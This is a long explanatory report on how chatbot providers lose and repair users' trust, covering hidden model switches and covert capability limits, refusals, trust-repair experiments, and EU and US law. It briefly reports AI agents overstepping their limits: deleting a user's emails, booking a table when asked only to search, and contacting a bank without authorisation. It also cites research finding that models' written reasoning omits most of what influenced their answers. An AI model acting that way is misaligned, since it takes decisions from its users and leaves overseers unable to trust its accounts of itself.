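Some users saw a sign of the switch. The forum post *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o* describes a "GPT-5 used" label appearing while the menu still showed GPT-4o, with no reason given. In another post, *Complaints about secretly switching models*, a user says they could accept GPT-5 but had a right to know which model they were talking to. Somebody replied that the ChatGPT team didn't monitor that forum. This treatment fell short of the standards of procedural justice because the display was inconsistent, users got no reason for the switch and they had nobody to hear their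 complaints.

Some users object to losing a model even when the company is open about the change. When OpenAI openly replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users protested, and the company brought GPT-4o back within days. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts from this protest and concluded that the loss of choice helped turn individual complaints into a campaign about users' rights. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, studied 61,846 posts up to March 2026 and found that people also judged whether the replacement was adequate and whether the company's decisions were reasonable. Both studies collected posts with the campaign's hashtag, and Lai's came from only 381 accounts, so they show what protesters objected to but not how many users agreed.

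### Visible and hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests for signs of misuse. If a request seemed to involve cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic said in its launch post that it would tell users whenever this happened, and that it expected the switch to occur in fewer than 5% of sessions.

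The launch also included a hidden limit on requests about developing the most advanced language models. Anthropic disclosed it in the system card, a 319-page safety document, which said the limit would "not be visible to the user". According to the passage Willison (2026) quotes, Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make it less effective, for instance by changing the user's prompt or adjusting the model's internal workings. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes this as a switch to a less capable model, but according to the system card there would be no such switch.

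Weakening an answer is harder to detect than switching models, because users can easily mistake a deliberately poor answer for an ordinary error. The provider benefits from any tolerance people have for errors. In this case, researchers found the passage within hours. Critics called the hidden limit "secret sabotage", according to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. The next day Anthropic apologised and promised to make the limit visible, with Opus 4.8 answering the affected requests.

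The launch offers a rough comparison between open and hidden limits. Anthropic estimated that the hidden limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, far less than the visible ones, yet it caused most of the outrage. Concealment was only part of the reason. The hidden limit applied to AI researchers, who are unusually likely to read a system card and complain in public, and some objected to the restriction itself because Anthropic could still use its best model for the same research. Visible limits also annoyed people. When Anthropic announced the change on X, one user complained about having to stop the replacement model, switch back and try again.

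### Flagged and suspended accounts

OpenAI used a similar system for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated monitors checked for suspicious cybersecurity activity and sent risky requests to the older GPT-5.2. At first, only a test version of one Codex program displayed a notice when this happened, and OpenAI promised to add notices to the others within days. Some developers could therefore have been switched to the weaker model without being told.

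These checks initially applied to accounts, so one suspicious pattern could affect a developer's later, harmless work. A developer could regain GPT-5.3-Codex by verifying their identity, which meant giving OpenAI more personal information. Customers who connected their own software to the model faced a stricter penalty. OpenAI might temporarily revoke their access if suspicious activity exceeded "defined thresholds", according to a warning quoted in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*. Their software would then receive the error code "cyber_policy", which indicates the subject but not the request that caused the problem.

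An account ban harms a user much more than a refusal does. If the caterer were banned, she could lose her saved conversations and files as well as access to the chatbot, and if she weren't told why, she wouldn't know what to dispute.

Sometimes a provider withdraws a model because of a government order. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for everyone three days after launching it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the US government had ordered the company to keep foreign nationals from using the model, and that Anthropic could not immediately and reliably check users' nationality. Users who knew this had less reason to blame Anthropic, just as employees have less reason to blame their manager when they learn that the manager was following orders.

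### What experiments on refusals found

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, tested how people react to refusals with and without reasons. They showed 599 American adults 18 questions each, with prepared responses from an AI system. Each participant saw zero, two or four refusals, and half of the remaining answers were true and half were false. Some refusals gave a reason, either that the system couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information.

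Participants were most satisfied with true answers, less satisfied with false answers and least satisfied with refusals, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. This is consistent with people tolerating errors better than refusals, but participants had to judge accuracy for themselves, so many may have believed the false answers. The ratings also measured satisfaction with each response, not trust.

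Giving a reason for refusals helped only when they were rare. With two refusals, it raised average satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 out of 5. With four, satisfaction rose from 1.24 to 1.41, which could have been chance. People who saw two explained refusals were still slightly less satisfied with the 18 responses overall (3.21) than people who saw no refusals (3.38). The refusals also didn't make the system's other answers seem more accurate.

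The system in this experiment refused because it lacked information. A safety refusal implies a judgement about the request and perhaps about the person making it. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) compared five responses to requests that raise safety concerns, ranging from a flat refusal to full help. According to a summary by Nahar and colleagues, people preferred explained refusals to flat ones, but preferred full help to both.

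One of the five responses, partial compliance, gives general information but leaves out actionable details without saying so. People viewed flat refusals more negatively than partial compliance, according to *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026). But partial compliance resembles Anthropic's hidden limit, since the user may not realise that the chatbot has held something back. Ratings collected straight after an answer can't show how people would feel if they found out later.

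None of these experiments tested telling users about a model switch or giving them a way to appeal. The case for both rests mainly on users' complaints and on procedural justice research from other settings.

### When explanations mislead

A user who gets an unexplained refusal can ask the chatbot for its reasons, but the reply may be wrong. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) examined whether models' written reasoning mentioned the things that had influenced their answers, and found that it left out about 80% of them. Telling the models that somebody was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference. The research did not concern refusals, but it gives users reason to doubt a model's account of why it refused.

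If a separate classifier blocked the request, the model didn't make the decision and may have no record of it, so a reliable explanation would have to come from the software that did make it. The cause can also be hard for the user to guess, because text that they never typed can trigger a block. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* says that the classifiers check memory, files and search results as well as the user's latest message.

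A convincing explanation can also lead users to trust a decision they shouldn't. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations gave people unwarranted confidence. Those experiments did not involve decisions about the user, but a fluent account of why the caterer can't have a refund might similarly persuade her to drop a good claim.

Detailed reasons can help people who want to misuse a chatbot. If a provider revealed which phrase had triggered a block, an attacker could change it and try again. In a post reproduced by frb in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, Anthropic gave a version of this argument for hiding its limit. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be more robust, and the company expected the transparency users had asked for to result in more of their harmless requests being blocked.

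To discourage coordinated attacks, Anthropic charges for some requests that its classifiers block before Claude produces any output. It says it charges only in the categories where it wrongly blocks the fewest requests.

### A short statement and a real appeal

A provider could avoid most of these problems by stating only the rule it applied, the effect on the user and how to appeal. When the chatbot refuses to help with the caterer's letter to a former employee, the message might be: "We don't help with letters that reveal someone's medical history. You can still use this chat for other work. Ask for a review here." She could then take out the medical details or explain that the chatbot had misread the letter. A full explanation would also include the sentence that triggered the refusal and how the software scored it. That would help her rewrite the letter, but it would also help people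 evade the rule.

The results from Nahar and colleagues give some support to short reasons, since the ones they used were only a few words long, but they did not compare these with fuller ones. A short reason can still mislead if it leaves out how cautious the system is. Anthropic deliberately blocks some cybersecurity requests that it knows are probably harmless, so a notice that mentions only "cybersecurity" could make an innocent programmer feel accused. The provider could add that it also blocks many harmless requests, and saying so would not help attackers much.

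Claude's current notices come fairly close to this design. Users see that the model has switched and which model answered, and they can change a setting so that a blocked request pauses the conversation instead of switching models. They can also report a mistake, but Anthropic's help page describes these reports as a way to improve the safeguards and doesn't promise a decision on the user's own case.

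An appeal that can't change anything may still make people feel better about a decision. In a 1990 experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, students who could comment on a work target only after the experimenter had set it considered the process fairer than students who couldn't comment at all did. A provider could gain the same goodwill with an appeal form that nobody reads. To judge whether an appeal works, users would need to know who reviews it, how long a review takes and how often the provider reverses its decisions.

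The caterer would need more detail to challenge a denied refund or a ban than to reword a letter. If the supplier's chatbot rejected her claim because it misread the delivery date, telling her only that "the claim did not meet our policy" would hide the error. She would need to see the date it used and be able to send the delivery note to someone who could approve the refund.

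## Can trust be repaired, and do users leave after repeated failures?

After letting a user down, a provider can apologise, explain what happened, deny responsibility, correct the mistake, pay compensation or change the product. In experiments, most of these responses restore some trust, but usually not much. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) describes a meta-analysis of 22 experiments with 3,763 people, which compared robots that tried to repair trust after a failure with robots that did nothing. Apologies and explanations worked best, but the overall effect was so small that Connor Esterwood, who led the analysis, doesn't consider it practically meaningful. Many people keep using services they no longer trust, so a provider can retain users without regaining their trust.

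### Apologies and explanations

Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, compared three styles of apology. A rote apology was just "I'm sorry", an explanatory one added the cause of the mistake, and an empathic one described the trouble it might have caused. They showed 162 people conversations in which a chatbot got the time of a reservation wrong, invented an academic reference, or suggested nursing and teaching as careers to a woman who liked problem-solving. After the user in the conversation pointed out the problem, participants chose between two apologies, each followed by the same correct answer.

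Participants preferred explanatory apologies overall and liked rote ones least. For the biased career advice, however, they preferred the empathic apology, and some thought blaming the training data sounded like an excuse. They had no clear preference for the invented reference. The explanation in that case was that the chatbot generates text from patterns in its training data without checking the text, which gives users a good reason to expect more invented references. A candid explanation can lower trust, and perhaps should if the chatbot hasn't changed.

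Ashktorab and colleagues measured which apology people preferred, not whether it restored trust. Participants also judged someone else's conversation, which always ended with the woman satisfied. In a separate question, people were more willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after the wrong reservation time than after the invented reference or the biased advice.

Software can also show how it reached a wrong result. Konopka and Wiesche (2025), in *Can “AI” Repair Trust?*, tested this with a conversational agent that either misunderstood a request or failed to understand it. Different participants then got an apology, a question asking them to point out the error, a set of alternatives to choose from, or a local explanation, which scores how much each part of the request influenced the result. Apologies, alternatives and local explanations all produced more trust than no repair, but asking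 the user to find the error didn't help.

TU Dortmund's *Publication of a Study on AI Explainability and Trust Repair* describes a journal article by the same two researchers, based on an online experiment with 261 people. Human-like responses, such as apologies, and system-like ones, such as local explanations, restored stated trust about equally, but significantly more people kept using the agent after the system-like responses. This may be because seeing which word the agent misread helps a person rephrase the request, which an apology doesn't do. The experiment simulated a misunderstanding, and an explanation might help much less after a data leak.

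*Beyond bullshit* argues that a chatbot can't really apologise, because it probably lacks the moral agency that makes an apology matter. A chatbot may also be unable to keep a promise to do better. OpenClaw, for instance, saved a rule after deleting Summer Yue's emails, but it was still able to delete more. An apology from the provider means more, because the provider can change the product.

### Corrections and updates

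A chatbot can also correct a mistake before the user discovers it. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026), 120 people talked for about 15 minutes with Drew, a friendly chatbot that made small talk and then told them something false about health, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later in the session, they got a correction from Drew, from an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry or from a web page.

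All three corrections reduced belief in the false claim about equally. Participants rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7 on average after Drew's own correction, compared with 4.79 after Dr. Kerry's and 4.76 after the web page's. Ratings of Drew's expertise showed a similar gap. Some participants took Drew's correction as a sign of honesty, and one said they hadn't lost any trust in Drew.

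Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction doesn't damage a chatbot's credibility. Their experiment can't establish this, because they measured credibility only at the end and every participant received a correction. It does show that a chatbot keeps more credibility by admitting an error than by leaving someone else to correct it. This matters for the caterer's tax date, which the tax office will eventually correct if the chatbot doesn't. But Drew's correction was scripted, whereas a real chatbot would first have to find its own mistake.

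Trying to fix the problem seems to help even if the fix isn't perfect. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) cites research in which people trusted a robot more when it attempted a repair than when it did nothing.

Announcing an improvement can restore more trust than apologising. *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024) reports an experiment in which 300 people judged an AI's labels for pictures of shapes or animals. The AI was accurate at first, then much less accurate, then accurate again. Before the last phase, it apologised, denied responsibility, promised to do better, announced that its model had been updated, or did nothing. People who read about the update ended up trusting the AI more than they had at the start. Apologies were the next most effective, followed by promises and doing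 nothing, and denials were least effective.

The AI's accuracy was the same in every group, so the extra trust came from the announcement. Participants could tell whether the AI had recognised a cat or a dog, but few could check its label for a markhor, a kind of wild goat. A provider might therefore win back some trust by announcing an update that fixed nothing, at least until users noticed more errors. Pareek and colleagues did not test this, because their AI always improved.

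### Denial and compensation

Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati found in *I Don't Believe You* (2019) that denial can provoke people. Each of the 82 participants played a shooting game against a small humanoid robot, which promised not to freeze the player's spaceship and then froze it in the third round. With some players, the robot exclaimed that it had hit the wrong button, and with others it celebrated. After the round, it either apologised or denied having pressed the button.

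In the next round, players could freeze the robot's spaceship, although another choice usually earned them more points. These are the proportions who took revenge:

| What the robot did | Then apologised | Then denied it |
|---|---|---|
| Said it had hit the wrong button | 14% | 29% |
| Celebrated | 30% | 60% |

The urge to retaliate didn't last. By the players' second chance, retaliation didn't differ significantly between those who had seen an accident and those who had seen a celebration. Trust ratings after the game followed a different pattern. After an apparent accident, players trusted the robot more if it apologised than if it denied it (3.54 against 2.73 out of 7), but after a celebration, the choice between apology and denial made no significant difference.

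Other experiments mostly count against denial. In *Would You Trust Me Now?*, Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf found that denial caused more discomfort than an apology or compensation, whether the robot's failure was one of competence or integrity. In *Owning Mistakes Sincerely*, the 37 participants found AI agents that accepted the blame more intelligent and likeable than agents that blamed others. But *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* (2025) reports that denial helped restore trust in a robot during a game. Denial is also the right response to a false accusation. If ChatGPT never sent the disputed email to the FBI, OpenAI should say so and show the user the log.

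A company can also mislead people by calling a decision an accident. Kox and colleagues found that trust is easier to repair after an error than after a deliberate choice, so a provider that chose to collect data has a reason to blame a bug, and users would rarely catch the lie. Sebo and colleagues worry about robots disguising the cause of a failure in this way.

*A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025) tested responses to a robot's repeated failures and found that compensation was the most effective, raising trust and willingness to work with the robot again. Research on services is less favourable. Ashktorab and colleagues cite a study in which compensation gave people more immediate satisfaction, but an apology with an explanation did more for trust. After the American retailer Target was hacked, customers' views of the company worsened when compensation fell short of their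 expectations, according to a summary in *Reactions by Actual Data Breach Victims over Time*. A free month's subscription might satisfy the caterer after a bad menu, but she could find it insulting after strangers have read about her debts.

Different users may want different responses to a failure. *Trust repair strategies in conversational search* (2026), a thesis on financial chatbots, used a model of users' personalities to predict whether an apology, compensation or an explanation would work best, and the model was right 73.4% of the time. A provider using this method would have to profile its users' personalities, and users who discovered this could reasonably see it as another privacy surprise.

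### After the third mistake

In the best-known experiment on repeated failures, 240 people worked with a robot that made three mistakes. According to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Robot* (2023), none of the robot's four responses (apologies, denials, explanations and promises) fully restored its trustworthiness by the end. Lionel Robert, who ran the experiment with Esterwood, said the result supported the "three strikes and you're out" adage.

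*Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (Esterwood, 2023) describes the experiment in more detail and gives reasons for caution. The robot had to fetch boxes with the right serial numbers in a simulated warehouse, and its mistakes were bringing the wrong box. Participants rated its trustworthiness only once, after all three mistakes, so the experiment can't show that repairs worked at first and then stopped working. Trust may not have fully recovered even after the first mistake. In a related study that measured trust after each mistake, repairs had a significant effect only after the second.

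Promising not to repeat a failure is risky if the failure happens again. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites research in which trust fell more sharply after a robot broke a promise than after simpler repairs. If a chatbot has promised never to get a date wrong again, its next wrong date also breaks that promise, and users may start to doubt its integrity as well as its ability.

The three wrong boxes in the warehouse experiment are a poor model for three exposures of personal data. A person who is offered the wrong box can see the mistake and reject it, and loses only a few seconds. Strangers may keep a leaked conversation for years, and the user may never find out. The first exposure might destroy most of the user's trust, leaving less for later ones to damage. Or people might excuse one unprotected database as an accident but see three as a sign that the company is careless. The warehouse experiment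 doesn't show which is more likely.

*How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) found that trust also depended on when a mistake came and how severe it was, even when the error rate was the same. In the study, 364 people viewed 14 pictures labelled by an AI, either to find military threats or to protect children from harmful images on social media. For most participants, the AI wrongly flagged one harmless picture, at the beginning, at the end or at a random point.

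Research disagrees about whether early or late mistakes are worse. Freel and colleagues cite one study in which a robot lost more trust by failing at the end of a task, and another in which severe errors did more damage at the beginning. They warn that designers could influence users by arranging for good results to come last. A provider that asked for ratings only after easy successes would likewise overestimate its users' trust. Timing may also have raised Drew's ratings, because its correction came at the end of the conversation, shortly before people rated it.

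### Facebook users after Cambridge Analytica

Laboratory experiments usually last minutes, but real users have months to calm down, leave or get used to what happened. In March 2018 newspapers reported that a personality quiz on Facebook had collected data from the 270,000 people who used it and from their friends, who did not know. The quiz gathered 87 million records, which the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica used for political advertising. Facebook had known about the collection since late 2015 but had not told the people affected.

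*Reactions by Actual Data Breach Victims over Time* surveyed 380 American Facebook users in April 2018, just before and about two weeks after Facebook began telling people whether the quiz had taken their data. The 104 victims' trust in Facebook fell by 0.23 points on a seven-point scale, relative to the other users. Their intention to keep using it fell by 0.24 points. Six months later, 183 of the original group answered a third survey, and the victims no longer differed significantly from the rest.

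This doesn't mean that trust in Facebook recovered from the scandal. Everyone could have read about it before the first survey, when average trust was only 3.64 out of 7. The study compared victims with other users to measure the additional effect of learning that one's own data was involved, so it couldn't detect a loss of trust that both groups shared. It could also have missed a small lasting difference between them, because only 52 victims remained in the third survey.

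The researchers then ran an experiment to test why attitudes might recover. They asked 653 people to imagine that a fictional social network had exposed their data. Some read that most of their friends used only this network, while others read that their friends were spread across several. The first group, for whom leaving would be harder, rated their intention to stay 1.21 points higher and their trust 0.45 points higher, but also reported more inner conflict. This fits cognitive dissonance theory, which holds that people who can't easily change their behaviour bring their opinions into line with it.

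When participants answered the questions again several days later, feelings of violation had faded among those who could leave easily, but not among those who were locked in. The researchers suggest that the first group's attitudes recovered through self-perception: people notice that they are still using a service and conclude that they can't have minded much. The experiment didn't observe anyone's behaviour, so this explanation is tentative. If it is right, staying can cause apparent forgiveness as well as result from it.

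### Staying without forgiving

Some people stay because they no longer think that leaving would protect them. Researchers call this resignation, or breach fatigue when it follows repeated data breaches. Facebook users who had been through an earlier breach felt at least as wronged as those who hadn't, but only those with no earlier experience became significantly less willing to keep using Facebook. This study is closer to repeated exposure of personal data than the warehouse experiment is, but it is still weak evidence, because the two groups' falls in willingness, 0.17 and 0.30 points, may not really differ and Facebook may not have been responsible for the earlier breaches.

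Other people stay but limit what they put at risk. *Reactions by Actual Data Breach Victims over Time* cites one study in which customers affected by a retailer's data breach cut their spending by 32%, and another in which users of the food delivery company Zomato switched from digital payments to cash. Both changes were temporary. The switch to cash would not have shown up in a count of Zomato's users, because these people kept ordering.

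Some chatbot users limit what they type. Landerberg and colleagues asked 27 young adults in Sweden and Norway to use Snapchat's My AI for four weeks. Nearly all were unsure what data it collected or how Snapchat might use it, and many held back information for that reason. Several still followed its suggestions when little was at stake, and one was delighted with a carbonara recipe. Some found the chatbot more natural to use as the weeks passed, but several said they would stop after the study because of concerns about trust. Participants had agreed to use My AI, so their continued use during the study is poor evidence of whether they would have kept using it otherwise.

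Leaving a chatbot is easier than leaving Facebook in one respect, because the caterer's friends don't have to move with her. The Facebook results may therefore overstate how many chatbot users would stay. But the more her chatbot has learned about her menus, suppliers and writing style, the harder it is to leave, because she would have to teach all of this to a new one. She would also gain little by switching if the alternatives handled data the same way.

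She may also stay out of habit, or because the hours she saves on paperwork are worth more to her than the risk. Either way, she may not have forgiven the failure. Some users stay because they never found out about the wrong answer or the leaked conversation.

### Which repairs reduce the risk

Before she uses the chatbot again, the caterer needs to know whether the same thing could happen next week. For each of her five problems, the provider could respond in a way that mostly improves her impression of it or in a way that makes further harm less likely:

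| Failure | Mostly improves the impression | Reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tax date | An apology for the confusion | A correction before the deadline, with a link to the official date |
| Illness kept in memory | A promise to respect her privacy | Deletion of the note and everything derived from it |
| Debts on a public page | A free month's subscription | Removal of the page, and sharing limited to invited people |
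| Email sent without permission | A saved instruction to ask first | Removal of the agent's permission to send |
| Unexplained refusal | Friendlier wording | A review by someone who can reverse the decision |

An explanation can help a user prevent another failure if it is specific enough to act on. If a caterer learns that her AI agent sent an email because it took "draft" to mean "send", she can reword her requests or restrict its access to her mailbox. A general remark about training data gives her nothing to act on. Compensation can make up for part of a loss without preventing another one, although a large enough bill would give the provider a reason to fix the cause.

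Reducing the risk usually costs the provider more than making the product seem safer, and the experiment with the announced update suggests that users respond to the announcement as well as to the improvement. Some fixes are easier for users to check than others. The caterer can ask the agent to send a test email to see whether it still can, but she has no similar test for whether the note about her illness has been deleted.

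## What do laws and company rules require when a chatbot breaks trust?

If the caterer lives in the European Union, she can legally demand a copy of the data the provider holds about her and the deletion of the note about her illness. She has weaker rights over the wrong tax date and the one-line refusal. Courts have hardly begun to decide who is responsible when an agent sends an email without permission.

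### Wrong answers

A business that uses a chatbot to answer customers may have to pay for its mistakes. The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia, Canada. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot said that passengers who had already travelled could claim a lower bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. A page linked from the same answer gave the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied for the lower fare on time, but the airline refused.

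The tribunal treated this as negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement that costs money to someone who reasonably relies on it. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also saw no reason customers should check one part of a website against another. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88, the extra cost of the full fares, plus interest and fees.

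The Air Canada decision doesn't bind other courts. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, an email to other private-law scholars, Hedley (2024) called the decision low-level and its analysis rather superficial. Air Canada tried to rely on its contract terms but never produced them, so the case doesn't show whether a clear disclaimer would have protected the airline.

In June 2026, a Munich court ruled that AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows with its search results, are Google's own words, which makes the company liable for false claims in them. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules* that the ruling, if it holds, could affect every service that answers questions with AI.

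The caterer would have a harder case than Air Canada's customer, because the airline's chatbot was describing the airline's own fares, while hers was describing a tax office's deadline. Her provider would probably argue that it had warned that answers can be wrong and that she should have checked. She would also have to prove a loss, such as a late-filing penalty.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers about what a product does. In 2025 it finalised an order requiring DoNotPay to pay $193,000 for advertising its chatbot as a "robot lawyer" without testing whether its answers were as good as a lawyer's. Such cases concern advertising rather than individual wrong answers. Individuals can't sue under the FTC's main statute, but many state consumer laws let them sue over similar conduct.

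### Memories and exposed conversations

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people the right to ask a company what personal data it holds about them, why, and who has received it. The company normally has a month to reply. People can also demand deletion, with exceptions such as data the company needs for a legal claim. Someone who gets no proper answer can complain to a national data protection authority or go to court, and can claim compensation for harm, including distress.

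A provider can usually delete a saved memory more easily than something a model learned in training. Loomba and Leong (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, an article for the law firm ZwillGen, explain that saved information typically sits in storage that the company can search. They add that the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and lets people have errors corrected. In their example, a user with a gluten allergy asks for a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake, and the chatbot concludes that the user no longer has the allergy. The user could demand that the provider correct this error.

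California's privacy law also lets residents see, correct and delete their data. Loomba and Leong note that the law counts inferences used to profile a person as personal information, so it can cover a chatbot's conclusions about users as well as their own words. The state's privacy agency and attorney general enforce the law, and individuals can sue only over certain data breaches. Many other states have no comprehensive privacy law.

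When a conversation reaches strangers, the provider's duties depend on how it got there. Under the GDPR, a company must report a security breach to the data protection authority within 72 hours of discovering it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anybody at risk. It must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. A database left open on the internet would count as a breach, but a page that a user published by mistake probably wouldn't.

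The GDPR also bars default settings that open personal data to an unlimited number of people without intervention by the person the data is about. ChatGPT users had to tick a box before search engines could list their chats, so OpenAI could argue that it followed this rule, even though some users misunderstood what the box did.

Websites in the EU generally need users' consent before using trackers for advertising. Californians can opt out of having their data sold or shared for this purpose, including through a browser signal that websites must respect.

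### The fine against OpenAI

On 20 March 2023 a fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from using Italians' data, and in November 2024 it fined the company €15 million. According to the judgment on OpenAI's challenge (Tribunale di Roma, 2026), the Garante alleged that OpenAI had failed to report the breach to it, hadn't established a legal basis for training its models on personal data, and had published an inadequate privacy policy. It also alleged that OpenAI had failed to check users' ages and to run an information campaign that the Garante had ordered.

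The court annulled the fine on 18 March 2026 because it found that the Garante had no authority to impose it. When a company has a base in an EU country, that country's data protection authority leads any case that affects several countries. The Irish authority formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary in February 2024, a few weeks after the Garante opened proceedings. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before then, but the court held that the Garante should have transferred the case to Ireland.

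The judgment left open whether OpenAI had broken the law, as PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* stresses. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the decision against OpenAI as the only final one of its kind in Europe. This description leaves out the €5 million fine that the Garante imposed in 2025 on Luka, the company behind the companion chatbot Replika. Such fines go to the state rather than to the people whose data a company exposed.

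### When an agent buys, sends or deletes

In *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?*, Vogel (2026) reports that the investor Jason Yeh asked the assistant Instinct to find open dinner reservations. Instinct booked a table instead, which left him with a $200 cancellation fee. The loss could fall on Yeh, the restaurant or the company behind Instinct.

The restaurant could argue that Yeh made the booking. When a human agent makes a deal, it binds the person they represent if that person authorised it or acted in a way that made the other side reasonably believe they had. Software is not a legal person, so these rules don't apply neatly. However, laws in nearly all US states allow software to form a contract even if nobody reviewed what it did. They follow a 1999 model law, written when programs had much less freedom to choose their actions. Courts have not settled whether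 a user is bound when a software agent ignores a clear limit.

Consumer law sometimes protects people from purchases they didn't authorise. Consumers in the EU can cancel most online purchases within 14 days, but not purchases of fresh food or bookings for a meal on a set date, so the rule would not have helped Yeh or the journalist whose agent bought the eggs, even if they had been in the EU. American law caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use at $50, but a bank could argue that giving an agent the card details authorised the purchase.

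A user seeking compensation must first overcome the provider's terms of service, which often limit what the provider owes. Vogel reports that companies in California can no longer avoid civil liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, though the user must still prove the rest of the case. Air Canada lost with a similar argument. Vogel also describes a proposal by US senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy to extend federal anti-hacking law to developers and operators whose agents recklessly cause damage.

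The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers the destruction of data, unless people use that data professionally. It might help someone whose agent deletes family photos, but it wouldn't help a company like PocketOS that loses its business database. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

Liability law mostly compensates losses. The caterer objects that the agent took a decision away from her, so she may have nothing to claim if the email does no damage. She could also be liable herself, because the GDPR exempts purely personal activities but not those of a catering firm. If her agent sent a former employee's medical details to a supplier, the employee could complain about her firm.

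Banks and technology companies disagree about whether a customer's permission is enough for an agent to access an account. Vogel describes an agent that, without authorisation, called a bank to file a complaint. JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank would not let in outside agents it had not vetted. The White House adviser David Sacks replied that customers had shared their data willingly. How much responsibility a user takes on by clicking "allow" is also unsettled.

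### Refusals, bans and automated decisions

Users have no general right to know why a chatbot refused a request. The GDPR does restrict companies' solely automated decisions when these have legal or similarly significant effects, as a refusal of credit would. Companies may still make such decisions in some circumstances, for example with a person's explicit consent, but the person can then ask for human review and contest the result. These rules would hardly apply to a chatbot's refusal to help with a letter.

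Companies can't avoid these rules simply by dividing a decision between them. Noguera's *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21* discusses a December 2023 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. If the supplier's staff approve whatever their chatbot recommends, the caterer could argue that the chatbot decided her refund claim, but she would still have to show that the effect on her was serious enough.

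In February 2025 the court explained what people can ask to know about such a decision. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the ruling, says that the company must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how, and that handing over the algorithm is not enough. It might be appropriate to explain how much different data would have changed the result. For the caterer, this could mean learning which delivery date the supplier's chatbot had used and whether the correct one would have got her a refund.

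If the company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to the authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. A provider that withheld its reasons to stop people evading its filters might make a similar argument, but it couldn't decide alone whether that argument was valid.

Account bans fall between refusals and credit decisions in how seriously they affect people. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam found that Uber had made automated decisions when it deactivated several drivers' accounts. Those drivers lost their income, so a court might treat the loss of a chatbot account differently. A banned user in the EU could still request their data, which might include the message that triggered the ban.

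### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act does little about most of these failures. Since 2 August 2026, its Article 50 has required providers to make sure people know when they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* says this helps people adjust their trust. But the caterer already knows she is using a chatbot, and Article 50 doesn't require it to tell her what it remembers, explain a refusal or ask before it sends an email.

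The supplier who receives the email benefits more. Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series* explains that the Commission's guidelines apply this duty to agents that can deal with people while handling correspondence, negotiating or buying things. The guidelines go further than the wording of the Act, which refers to systems intended to interact with people, and they don't bind the courts.

The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, did not change the starting date for this duty. It gave providers of existing systems until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content. It also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness, to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The Act gives people a right to an explanation of some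 decisions made with high-risk systems, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk were also postponed.

National authorities enforce most of Article 50. The EU's AI Office is responsible when the same company provides both the system and the underlying model, as with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Users can complain to an authority, but the Act doesn't entitle them to compensation.

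### Rules that companies write for themselves

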